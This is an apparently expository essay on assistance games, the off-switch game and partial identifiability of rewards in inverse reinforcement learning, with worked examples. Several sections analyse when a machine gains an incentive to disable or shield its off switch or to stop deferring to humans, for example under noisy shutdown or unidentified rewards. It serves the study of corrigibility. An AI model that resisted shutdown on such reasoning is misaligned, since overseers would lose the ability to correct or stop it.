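# Assistance Games When Human Behaviour Cannot Identify the Reward

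## Assistance games and the argument that uncertainty makes a machine accept shutdown

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing exactly what that person wants. Its two players, a human and a machine, share one reward function, which gives each outcome a number that is higher when the outcome is better for the human. Both try to maximise that number, but only the human knows the function, so the machine has to work it out from what the human does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model under the name in its title, which most writers shorten to CIRL. In an interview with podcast host Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as the simplest case of a broader class and added that real situations involve many people and rewards that change.

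The model grew out of a complaint about how engineers usually build AI. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) calls the usual method the standard model, in which people write down a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. But people write objectives badly. A textbook example is a vacuum robot that earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt, so its best plan is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. A more capable machine with a wrong objective would also have a reason to stop anyone from correcting it, because it can't achieve that objective once it is switched off. Russell's often-quoted phrase for this is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument assumes only that the machine has an objective and some competence, not that it has an instinct for self-preservation.

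Assistance games seem to offer a way to make a machine accept shutdown. If the machine assigns some probability to being wrong about the human's reward, and treats a human's attempt to switch it off as evidence that it is wrong, it has something to gain by not disabling the switch. Researchers call a machine corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who order it. Here corrigibility would follow from uncertainty, without a separate rule about obedience. This is one of the main claims of Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The idea is still in use. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of AI systems that act on their own initiative, restates the off-switch argument in much the same form, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026)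 provides efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn to play an assistance game with many rounds.

### The game and the machine's belief

A CIRL game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and both players' actions. It also has a set Θ of possible reward parameters. Each θ in Θ determines a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H and the machine's action a_R. An initial distribution P₀ gives the probability of each pair of first state and θ, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

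The game begins with an initial state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, receive the same reward, and see each other's action. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

These rules don't reward the machine for obeying. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that the shared reward already gives the human a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, so the designer need not add either as a goal. Deference must also come from the shared reward, so the machine defers only when it estimates that deferring is the best move for the human.

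The estimate comes from Bayes' rule. The machine starts with a prior, its probabilities over Θ before it has seen anything. When the human takes an action a, the machine updates:

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) · P(θ′)

where the sum runs over every candidate θ′. The result is the machine's posterior, which becomes the prior for the next observation. The term P(a | θ) is a model of the human: how likely this person would be to do a if θ were her reward. Without such a model, behaviour carries no information about reward at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the posterior and the current state are all the machine needs to keep track of. Some optimal pair of strategies depends on nothing else.

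In a small example of an assistance game, a human wants office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, and the machine's prior over θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Then the machine can make 90 of either item or 50 of each, and the game ends. Suppose the human makes two staples exactly when θ is below 1/3. If the machine sees her make two staples, its posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 75 in expectation, fifty of each 50, and ninety paperclips only 15, so the machine makes staples.

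The machine is still uncertain about θ when it does this. It has only replaced its spread of possibilities with their mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this is optimal in any final phase where the machine acts alone and learns nothing more. In that phase, an uncertain machine behaves exactly like one that is certain of the average reward function.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

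CIRL takes its name from an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, while IRL searches for a reward function that would explain given behaviour. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, traces the idea to 1997, when he and two biologists wanted to train a simulated insect to move like a real one and found that they did not know what reward flies and cockroaches were maximising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given way of behaving is optimal. This set is usually large, so even early algorithms had to pick one member of it by a rule of thumb.

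IRL falls short of assistance in two ways. First, a robot that watches someone's morning routine and adopts the reward it infers will try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. This is easy to fix, and assistance games avoid it by having the machine maximise the human's reward. The second problem is more fundamental. IRL assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, but people who know that a machine is learning from them will teach it. In the office-supplies game, a human with θ = 0.49 would make two staples if she were alone, for a value of 1.02. In the optimal solution she makes one of each, worth 1.00, because the machine then produces fifty of both (worth 50 to her) instead of ninety staples (worth 45.9). Her choice lowers the value of her own output by 0.02 but raises the value of the machine's output by about 4. The machine's inferences from her behaviour must therefore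 take into account how she expects it to respond.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, cut the assistance game down to one decision. The machine has a single action available, a, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, and the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine moves first. It can do a at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, an outcome that counts as 0. Or it can defer, which means proposing a and then carrying out whatever the human decides. These are the payoffs, which both players share:

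| Machine's move | Human presses the off switch | Human lets a go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defers | 0 | U |

The human's choice makes a difference only in the bottom row. Write π(U) for the chance that she lets the action go ahead when it is worth U. Acting at once then has an expected value of E[U], switching off has 0, and deferring has E[π(U)U], since the human collects U only when she lets a proceed. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative:

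Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

If Δ is positive, the machine does best by leaving the decision to the human. If Δ is negative, it does better by acting or shutting itself down without asking her.

Suppose the action a is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. A rational human lets a go ahead if it is worth +10 and presses the switch if it is worth −8, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine therefore gains Δ = 6 − 2.8 = 3.2 by deferring, even though acting at once already has a positive expected value.

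Theorem 1 of *The Off-Switch Game* generalises this. Here, the human is rational if she lets the action a go ahead whenever U ≥ 0 and stops it otherwise. With a rational human, Δ is never negative, and it is strictly positive whenever the machine assigns positive probability to both U > 0 and U < 0.

The proof compares deferring with each alternative in turn. Deferring has the same result as acting at once when U is positive, and turns every negative U into 0, so its advantage over acting is the expected size of the losses that the human prevents. Its advantage over switching off is the expected size of the gains that she lets through. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts:

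Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) )

Neither amount can fall below zero, and both are above zero if U might be positive or negative. With the numbers above they are 6 and 3.2, which gives 3.2 again.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken the result to the standard theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. The value of information is how much the machine's expected payoff rises if it learns something before choosing. Here the human's verdict is a free report on the sign of U. The machine can expect 2.8 without the report and 6 with it, so the report is worth 3.2, the same as Δ. The analogy is slightly loose because a deferring machine has to do as the human says, while someone who receives ordinary information may ignore it. With a rational human, having to obey doesn't lower the machine's expected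 payoff, because it would never want to overrule her.

The argument works only if the human's decision depends on U. Suppose the switch instead trips at random half the time, for example because of lightning. Deferring then yields 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4, while acting at once yields 2.8, so Δ = −1.4 and the machine has an incentive to shield its switch. It would have the same incentive if a human pressed the switch for reasons unrelated to U.

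The incentive to defer also shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. If a is worth +10 with probability p and −8 otherwise, Δ is the smaller of 10p and 8(1 − p). At p = 0.9 it is 0.8, and at p = 0.99 it is only 0.08. At p = 1 it is zero, and the machine is indifferent between deferring and acting. Any doubt about the human then makes acting the better choice. For example, if the machine is certain of +10 and expects her to stop it by mistake one time in a hundred, deferring yields 9.9 and Δ is −0.1. According to a corollary in *The Off-Switch Game*, deferring is optimal for a machine that is certain of the reward only if the human is rational.

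*Human Compatible* retells the game with a robot assistant that could book an expensive hotel for its owner. The booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to +60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, while waiting for her decision is worth 18. Russell then makes the general claim that as long as the robot is not completely certain that it is about to do what she would do, it will prefer to let her switch it off.

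That sentence is stronger than Theorem 1, which assumes a rational human. Human error can cancel the incentive even when the machine is uncertain. The theorem also assumes that the human knows what the action a is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) object in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* that earlier work on the problem gave humans all the information the machine has, which is least plausible for the machines that worry people most. In the game, the machine's only evidence is the human's verdict. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a machine with another source might disable its switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and that simply building today's systems as solutions to one would not meaningfully reduce the risk of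 catastrophe, because current methods cannot keep track of the right kind of uncertainty.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

So far, evidence has reduced the machine's uncertainty, but often it cannot eliminate it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a small example in which a human and a robot build a shape out of blocks, and the robot does not know which of two shapes the human has in mind. The human first puts down a single block, which she would do for either shape. Because the move is equally likely under both, Bayes' rule leaves the robot's belief unchanged.

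In that task, later blocks can still reveal the shape. A reward function is unidentified when even unlimited data cannot distinguish it from some other reward function, because both predict the same behaviour in every situation the machine gets to observe. Reward functions that cannot be distinguished using a given source of behaviour form an equivalence class. For example, someone who has never had to choose between two outcomes has not shown which she prefers, so reward functions that differ only in that preference fit her behaviour equally well.

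In the example of the action worth +10 or −8, suppose reward function θ₁ makes it worth +10, θ₂ makes it worth −8, and both assign the same probability to everything the machine has seen the human do. Each observed human action a_H multiplies the odds between them by P(a_H | θ₁) / P(a_H | θ₂), which is always 1. The odds therefore stay at their initial 0.6 to 0.4, even after a million observations. Does deference then last forever, or does it fail?

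One worry about Theorem 1 is that a machine that keeps learning will eventually lose its uncertainty. *Human Compatible* agrees that the robot will then stop deferring, and distinguishes two cases. If the prior gave the true reward some probability, the robot ends up certain and right, and nobody has reason to switch it off. If the prior excluded the true reward, the robot can end up certain and wrong. For example, suppose a robot has ruled out every value below 25 cents for a paperclip, but its owner values them at 12 cents. The robot becomes certain that the value is 25 cents and, like older machines with fixed objectives, no longer asks permission or lets its owner turn it off. Critics raise a related objection, known as fully updated deference, that a machine that has learned all it can from humans has no further reason to defer to them.

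An unidentified reward seems to protect against both correct and mistaken certainty, because the machine never becomes certain. It continues to give some probability to U > 0 and some to U < 0, which is the only condition Theorem 1 places on its beliefs, so Δ would seem to stay at 3.2 indefinitely. Russell describes the problem, which he takes from Alan Turing, as one of "retaining power, forever" over entities far more powerful than ourselves, and an incentive that fades as the machine learns is a poor solution to that. Yet in this argument the human stays in charge because the machine fails to converge, whereas the 2016 CIRL paper closed with the hope of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along".

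The same body of work contains an argument for the opposite conclusion. Russell grants in *If We Succeed* that if nothing can resolve uncertainty about objectives, it may be averaged out, leaving an equivalent problem with one definite objective. He rejects this treatment only where further evidence about the true objective can still arrive. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* names human behaviour as the ultimate source of such evidence, but here, by assumption, the behaviour the machine observes cannot distinguish the two rewards. The machine in the office-supplies game was in a similar position when it replaced its uncertainty about θ with 1/6. If the machine averages over the two rewards here, the value of a is 2.8, which is above zero, so it acts without asking.

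## Working out which reward functions behaviour leaves open

The arguments from permanent uncertainty for and against deference both assume that several reward functions would still fit the human's behaviour after unlimited observation. Which ones fit depends on what the machine observes and on the planner, the process that turns the human's reward function into behaviour. Suppose for now that the machine knows the planner exactly, including how often the human errs. If it has to infer the planner as well, more reward functions fit the behaviour.

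*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for finding the reward functions that behaviour leaves open. It treats the source of behaviour as a function f, which takes a reward function R and returns everything the machine would see, given unlimited time, if R were the human's reward. Two reward functions belong to the same equivalence class exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂), so finding the class of R means finding every change to R that leaves f(R) the same. If g(R) is whatever the machine needs to work out, such as the best course of action, then the ambiguity does no harm when any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g.

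### Rewards that make a policy optimal

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The simplest planner is a human who always follows an optimal policy. For this case, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* provides a test of whether a reward function makes an observed policy π optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state it as follows, for rewards that depend only on the state. For every action a,

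(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R is the list of state rewards, I is the identity matrix, and P_π and P_a hold the transition probabilities when the human follows π and when she takes action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is her expected total discounted reward from each state if she follows π. The inequality compares following π now with taking a once and then returning to π. If no such deviation improves on π in any state, π is optimal. Each inequality is linear in R, so the solutions form a convex region with flat sides.

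That region always contains the reward function that is zero everywhere. When R = 0, the left-hand side of the test is zero for any π. A human with this reward is indifferent between all outcomes, so whatever she does is optimal. The same is true of any reward that is equal in every state, and Amin and Singh point out that no sequence of further experiments on an optimal human can rule these rewards out.

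The problem persists in current work. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) learn from several imperfect people instead of one perfect one. They assume a known limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result, and keep only the reward functions that satisfy every limit. Adding a person never enlarges this feasible set, and strictly shrinks it if that person is close enough to optimal and spends enough time on state–action pairs that nobody had tried. But a constant reward satisfies every limit, and they warn that a solver may return it.

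This degeneracy is less serious for an assistance game than it looks. Ng and Russell's test only determines whether a reward function permits the behaviour, while Bayes' rule takes into account how probable the reward function makes it. A Boltzmann-rational human, who chooses better options more often with a set amount of noise, would choose at random if her reward were zero. If she chooses tea over coffee nine times in ten, the machine soon assigns the zero reward a very low probability. The machine also needs an assumption about how an optimal human breaks ties. If it assumes she breaks them at random, a steady preference for tea is also evidence against the zero reward. The lasting ambiguity is between reward functions that predict her choices equally well.

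### Scaling, shaping and redistribution

Positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, never changes which actions are best, but it can change how often people choose them. A Boltzmann-rational human in state s picks action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected value of taking a and acting optimally afterwards. A higher β means fewer mistakes. Doubling every reward doubles the gaps between Q-values, so the human errs less often. A machine given β can therefore infer the scale of the human's rewards from their error rate.

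Potential-based shaping moves reward from one time to another. Take any function Φ that gives a number, the potential, to each state, with zero for states where the episode ends. The shaped reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows. Suppose a person in state A can go straight to the final state C or go there through B, with γ = 0.9. Set Φ(B) = −10 and the other two potentials to zero.

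| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7 |
| B to C | 4 | 4 − (−10) = 14 |
| A to C | 5 | 5 |

The route through B is worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 before shaping and −7 + 0.9 × 14 = 5.6 after it, and the direct route is worth 5 both times. The first step is pleasant under the original reward function and quite unpleasant under the shaped one, yet an optimal person goes through B under either. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 does so about 65% of the time under either. Shaping preserves behaviour in general because the potentials of the intermediate states cancel along any route, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every route from there.

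The third change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, applies when an action can lead to more than one next state. It raises the reward for some of these outcomes and lowers it for others while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose a café sells a surprise lunch that is fish half the time and curry the other half. Under θ₁ the customer values fish at +10 and curry at −8, and under θ₂ these values are swapped. Skipping lunch is worth 0. The surprise lunch is worth 1 on average under both, so she orders it equally often in either case. If the machine sees only her orders and not her reaction to the food, it can't learn which dish she likes.

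Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proves that shaping and redistribution together account for all of the ambiguity when the human is Boltzmann-rational. The ratio between her probabilities of choosing a and b in state s is exp(β[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]). Her behaviour therefore determines the differences between Q-values within a state but not their common level, which the potential Φ represents with one number per state. Q-values depend on the reward only through its average over next states, so her behaviour also leaves open how the reward is divided among those states.

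Economists reached much the same result by fitting models to people's choices over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare these models with IRL. Both fields arrived at the same formula for choice probabilities, and in both, many reward functions explain the same choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, characterise the ambiguity for a related planner that trades reward against keeping its choices random. When rewards depend only on the state and the action, redistribution is no longer a source of ambiguity, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) identifies shaping as the only ambiguity left, however rich the data.

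### What each source of behaviour leaves undetermined

Skalse and colleagues worked out the equivalence classes for several sources of behaviour. Besides policies, they consider trajectory comparisons, in which a person judges which of two sequences of states and actions is better. In the noiseless version, she always prefers the one with the higher total reward. In the noisy version, she prefers it more often as the difference in total reward grows, again with a known β. Their results assume unlimited data and a fixed environment.

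| What the machine observes | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including scaling, shaping and redistribution |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and the reward of steps that can never be reached |
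| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only the reward of impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least scaling and everything listed for the noisy version |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments | At least scaling and the reward of impossible steps, and in some environments more |

Noise in a person's choices helps identify her reward function, because the frequency of her errors shows how strong her preferences are. If she never erred, her choices would show only the order of her preferences, which can be too little to act on. With only a ranking of fish above soup and soup above curry, for example, the machine can't determine whether she would take soup for certain over the surprise lunch. But the advantage of noise depends on it having exactly the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues caution that real people are rarely perfectly optimal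 or perfectly Boltzmann-rational.

Comparisons also settle the café case. When the customer compares a lunch that turned out to be fish with one that turned out to be curry, she is judging the outcomes rather than the gamble that led to them, so redistribution of reward between those outcomes can now be detected.

The first two rows assume that the machine knows what the human would do in every state. Usually it sees her visit only some of them. A Boltzmann-rational human tries every action sooner or later, so the only added ambiguity is in the rewards of steps she can never reach. An optimal human may never visit large parts of her environment. The machine then learns little about the rewards there, except that they are too low to make her go. Emergencies and shutdowns may well be among the states she avoids.

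### People who discount inconsistently

All of these results assume exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Behavioural scientists find that hyperbolic discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt) for a constant k, describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) extends the theory to people who discount this way. In its example, buying a gym membership has reward −1, working out one step later has reward −16, and the benefits one step after that have reward 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so it is better than going home, which is worth 0. After the purchase, though, the workout and its benefits are worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

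A naïve person ignores this reversal, buys the membership and never exercises, while a sophisticated person foresees it and doesn't buy. Skalse and Abate define a noisy version of each and prove that either one's behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of shaping.

A machine might be meant to help a hyperbolic discounter by finding the plan that would be best with consistent, exponential discounting. But in nearly every environment where episodes end, for any reward function she might have, another reward function produces the same behaviour and a different best plan. The only exception is when her discounting and the machine's give the next step the same relative weight, and even then the best plan can be ambiguous in some environments if the weights differ at later steps. So even with unlimited observation of someone who buys gym memberships she doesn't use, the machine may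 be unable to tell whether the best plan for her includes exercise.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. Representational ambiguity arises because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. An optimal human would act identically under either version in every possible environment, so the machine does not need to tell them apart. Experimental ambiguity arises when two reward functions predict the same behaviour in the environments where the machine has observed the human, but different behaviour elsewhere.

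Amin and Singh give the example of a maze in which a person always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller reward, so the person passes through it only when it lies on a shortest path to x. An experimenter could test this by moving the walls so that x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four. If the person then heads for y, the second explanation is right. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could design any environment would find the reward function, up to its units, using a modest number of environments that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. They consider such an experimenter unrealistic.

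Many applications don't need to resolve even experimental ambiguity. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Route advice only requires ranking routes the way travellers do. Skalse's thesis shows that if a machine learns a reward from a Boltzmann-rational human and uses it in the same environment with the same discount factor, the reward functions that the human's behaviour leaves open rank all policies in the same order.

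Representational ambiguity can still matter in the off-switch game. Adding a constant to the rewards is harmless only if it is also added to the value of switching the machine off, which the game fixes at 0. Suppose a machine has watched someone choose between fish and curry, but never between a dish and nothing. Values of +10 for fish and −8 for curry explain her choices as well as +30 and +12, because the gap is 18 in both cases. Curry is worse than switching off under the first pair of values and better under the second. Her choices therefore don't determine the sign of U, on which the whole case for deference depends.

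### The posterior after unlimited data

An equivalence class is only a list of candidates. To compare deferring with acting, the machine also needs their probabilities. Within the class, observation leaves the odds where the prior put them, as in the earlier example with +10 and −8. Now take the true reward function and one outside its class. In some situation they predict different probabilities, and there the true one will on average give what the human does a higher likelihood. If such situations keep recurring, the odds in favour of the true one grow without limit, and the outsider's probability goes to zero. With finitely many candidates, the posterior therefore approaches

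P(θ | unlimited data) = P(θ) / P(C) for θ in C, and 0 for every other θ

where C is the class that contains the true reward function and P(C) is its total prior probability, which must be above zero. This is just the prior restricted to C and rescaled to add up to 1.

In the café example, suppose the machine starts with probability 0.45 for θ₁ (likes fish), 0.30 for θ₂ (likes curry) and 0.25 for θ₃, under which both dishes are worth −1. With β = 1, a customer with θ₁ or θ₂ orders the surprise lunch 73% of the time, and one with θ₃ orders it 27% of the time. Each order multiplies the odds of θ₁ against θ₃ by e, about 2.7, and each skipped lunch divides them by e. Suppose the customer orders on seven days out of ten.

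| | Likes fish (θ₁) | Likes curry (θ₂) | Likes neither (θ₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| After ten days | 0.596 | 0.398 | 0.006 |
| Unlimited data, if θ₁ or θ₂ is true | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

Ten days are nearly enough to rule out θ₃, but the odds of θ₁ against θ₂ stay at the three to two the designer chose, however long the machine observes. If the designer had started with probabilities of 0.74 for θ₁ and 0.01 for θ₂, the machine would end up almost certain that the customer likes fish, without any evidence favouring θ₁ over θ₂.

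Starting from a neutral prior does not free the designer from this responsibility, because the designer must still decide what the prior should be neutral about. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that a uniform prior over all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others. The café example shows a similar effect. Suppose the values of fish and curry are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the customer chooses between fish, the surprise lunch and nothing. Fish and nothing are then each best with probability 3/8, and the surprise lunch with probability 1/4. Lazzati and Metelli construct priors that treat the possible policies evenly, but a designer who wants to treat something else evenly will get different weights.

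The scale of each reward function matters because the machine averages across them. If it has seen only which actions are optimal, it can't distinguish θ₂ from a version with all rewards ten times larger, because both make the same actions optimal. But the two versions give different averages. If fish are worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 (under θ₂) with probability 0.4, the average is 2.8. With −80 in place of −8, it is −26. The machine can't tell from behaviour which average is right, so it has to rely on its prior over scales.

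### When the environment changes

Suppose the café now lets customers choose their dish, and the machine can order fish. That order is worth +10 under θ₁ and −8 under θ₂, which have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Ordering fish is the action a from the off-switch game, and this example shows how the machine could hold those beliefs after any amount of observation. When the café served only surprise lunches, the ambiguity was harmless because ordering was the best action under both reward functions. Now the best order is fish under θ₁ and curry under θ₂.

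Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any choice of expected rewards for actions in the new environment, some reward function in the old equivalence class produces exactly those values wherever the transition probabilities have changed. This holds for every source of behaviour that leaves redistribution undetermined, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies.

Skalse's thesis adds that the change in the environment can be as small as you like. If fish is worth −99 and curry +101, raising the share of fish in the surprise lunch from 50% to 51% lowers the average from 1 to −1, and the customer should stop ordering. This argument needs very large rewards that happen to almost cancel in the old environment. If the prior limits every reward to between −10 and +10, a lunch worth 1 on average before the change is worth between 0.82 and 1.18 after it, and the customer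 should still order. So a sensible bound on rewards protects against small changes, but not against one as large as letting customers choose their dish.

The theorem also assumes that rewards depend on outcomes. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, redistribution is impossible, but shaping can still mislead because potentials that cancel under the old transition probabilities need not cancel under new ones. Shaping can also mislead when the discount factor changes. With γ = 0.8 instead of 0.9, the route through B in the earlier example is worth 5.2 under the original reward and 4.2 under the shaped one. The direct route is still worth 5, so it is worse than the route through B under the original reward but better under the shaped one.

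The whole purpose of inferring preferences is often to use them in changed environments. Rawat and Rust give the example of economists who estimated Danish car buyers' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and used them to predict the effects of a lower tax. An assistant that can do things its user never could is in a similar position, because it must use the choices she made among her own options to evaluate options she didn't have.

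The problem also arises when people try to predict what machines will do. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an AI trained to label computer code as correct or incorrect. Even if every training label is right, the AI may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the human engineer would say about it. Both goals produce the same behaviour in training, but they lead to different labels on code designed to fool the engineer.

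Unknown beliefs can have the same effect as an unknown reward. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider a medical AI that knows how two treatments affect its usual patients and must choose between them for patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug. Two causal models fit all the data on the usual patients. Under the first model, treatment 1 succeeds in 80% of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 in 20%, while under the second model the rates are 40% and 80%. An observer who doesn't know which model the AI uses can't predict its choice.

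Bellot and colleagues also show that behaviour still narrows the possibilities. In this example, the AI's estimate of the advantage of treatment 1 must lie between −0.4 and +0.8, whereas without data it could lie anywhere between −1 and +1. They derive an exact condition for when such limits are tight enough to rule out a decision. An observer is more likely to be able to rule one out if the blood pressure that the drug imposes was already common among the usual patients.

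## Testing whether the remaining uncertainty gives a reason to defer

After unlimited data, the machine in the café still assigns probability 0.6 to θ₁, under which the customer likes fish, and 0.4 to θ₂, under which she likes curry. It can order fish, which is worth +10 under θ₁ and −8 under θ₂. Whether it has a reason to ask her first depends much more on what it would learn from her answer about the order's value than on how uncertain it is.

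Write π(θ) for the chance that the human lets the action go ahead if θ is her reward function. The incentive to defer is then Δ = E[π(θ)U] − max(E[U], 0), and a rearrangement that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use turns it into the smaller of two amounts:

Δ = min( Pr(stop) · E[−U | stop], Pr(allow) · E[U | allow] )

The first amount is the harm she prevents by stopping the action, minus any benefit she blocks. The second is the benefit she lets through, minus any harm. Δ is positive only if both amounts are positive. To test this, the machine can estimate the action's value given that she stops it, and again given that she allows it. It has a positive incentive to defer exactly when both responses are possible and the estimate is negative if she stops the action and positive if she allows it.

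The table applies the test to three situations. In each, the machine gives probability 0.6 to the first value and 0.4 to the second.

| Possible values of the action | Chance that the human allows it | Acting at once | Deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or +4 | 1 for both | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0 |
| +10 or −8 | 1 for +10, 0 for −8 | 2.8 | 6 | 3.2 |
| +10 or −8 | 0.5 for both | 2.8 | 1.4 | −1.4 |

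The machine's uncertainty about which reward function is true, measured by entropy, is 0.97 bits in every row.

### Rewards that agree, and rewards that an answer can separate

When the action is worth +10 or +4, a rational human allows it either way, so deferring and acting at once have the same result. If lunch gets cold while the machine waits, which lowers its value by 0.1, Δ falls to −0.1 and the machine orders without asking. If waiting does no harm but she presses the switch by mistake one time in a hundred, deferring yields 7.524 and Δ is about −0.08. Replacing +10 with +1,000 makes the machine far less sure what the action is worth, but Δ is still zero. With values of only +1 and −1 and a rational human, Δ is 0.4.

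When the action is worth +10 or −8 and a rational human knows which, the machine passes the test easily, because deferring is worth 3.2 more than acting. The machine's estimate of the order's value drops to −8 if she stops it and rises to +10 if she allows it. The machine also learns from her answer which dish she likes, so if it proposes fish again the next day, it can already predict her response and Δ is zero.

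So the machine could not tell these two reward functions apart from her orders of surprise lunches, the only behaviour it had seen, but it can do so by proposing fish once and watching her response. With more than two candidates, several may remain possible after one answer, but if she is rational, they all imply the same judgement of the proposed action as hers.

The last row of the table describes a human who allows the action with the same probability p whatever her reward function is. Deferring to her yields 2.8p, which is never more than the 2.8 from acting at once. At p = 0.5, Δ is −1.4, the same as when lightning tripped the switch half the time. The machine fails the test because its estimate stays at 2.8, above zero, whatever she answers.

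### Uncertainty that no answer can reduce

The result holds for any number of reward functions and any values. Suppose the human allows the action with the same probability p under every reward function that the machine still considers possible. Since p is a constant, E[π(θ)U] = pE[U], and therefore

Δ = pE[U] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ equals −(1 − p)E[U] if E[U] is zero or more, and pE[U] if E[U] is negative. Because p lies between 0 and 1, Δ is never positive. It is zero only if E[U] is zero or the human is certain to choose what the machine would have done anyway.

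This applies to any equivalence class that accounts for the human's responses to proposals. Her response has the same probability under every reward function in such a class, so π is constant across the class. After unlimited data, the machine gives positive probability only to reward functions in that class, so its remaining uncertainty, however large, gives it no positive incentive to defer.

This resolves the conflict between the two arguments about permanent uncertainty. Theorem 1 assumes a rational human who knows what the action is worth. She would respond differently to +10 and −8, so her response would end the machine's uncertainty. The argument for lasting deference applied the theorem to a machine that could never tell the two values apart. But if the machine is still uncertain after she responds, she isn't the human the theorem describes, so Δ can't stay at 3.2 whether or not the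 uncertainty ends.

Two remarks by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues come close to this result, though neither mentions unidentified rewards. One is a warning against treating the human as an ordinary part of the environment. A machine that did so would model her decision as a chance event with a fixed probability, independent of U. Deferring would then give it a weighted average of U and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two. Their paper treats this as a modelling choice that a designer should avoid. But when the reward is unidentified, her decision can be independent of U even in a perfect model of her, because her answer has the same probability under every remaining reward function.

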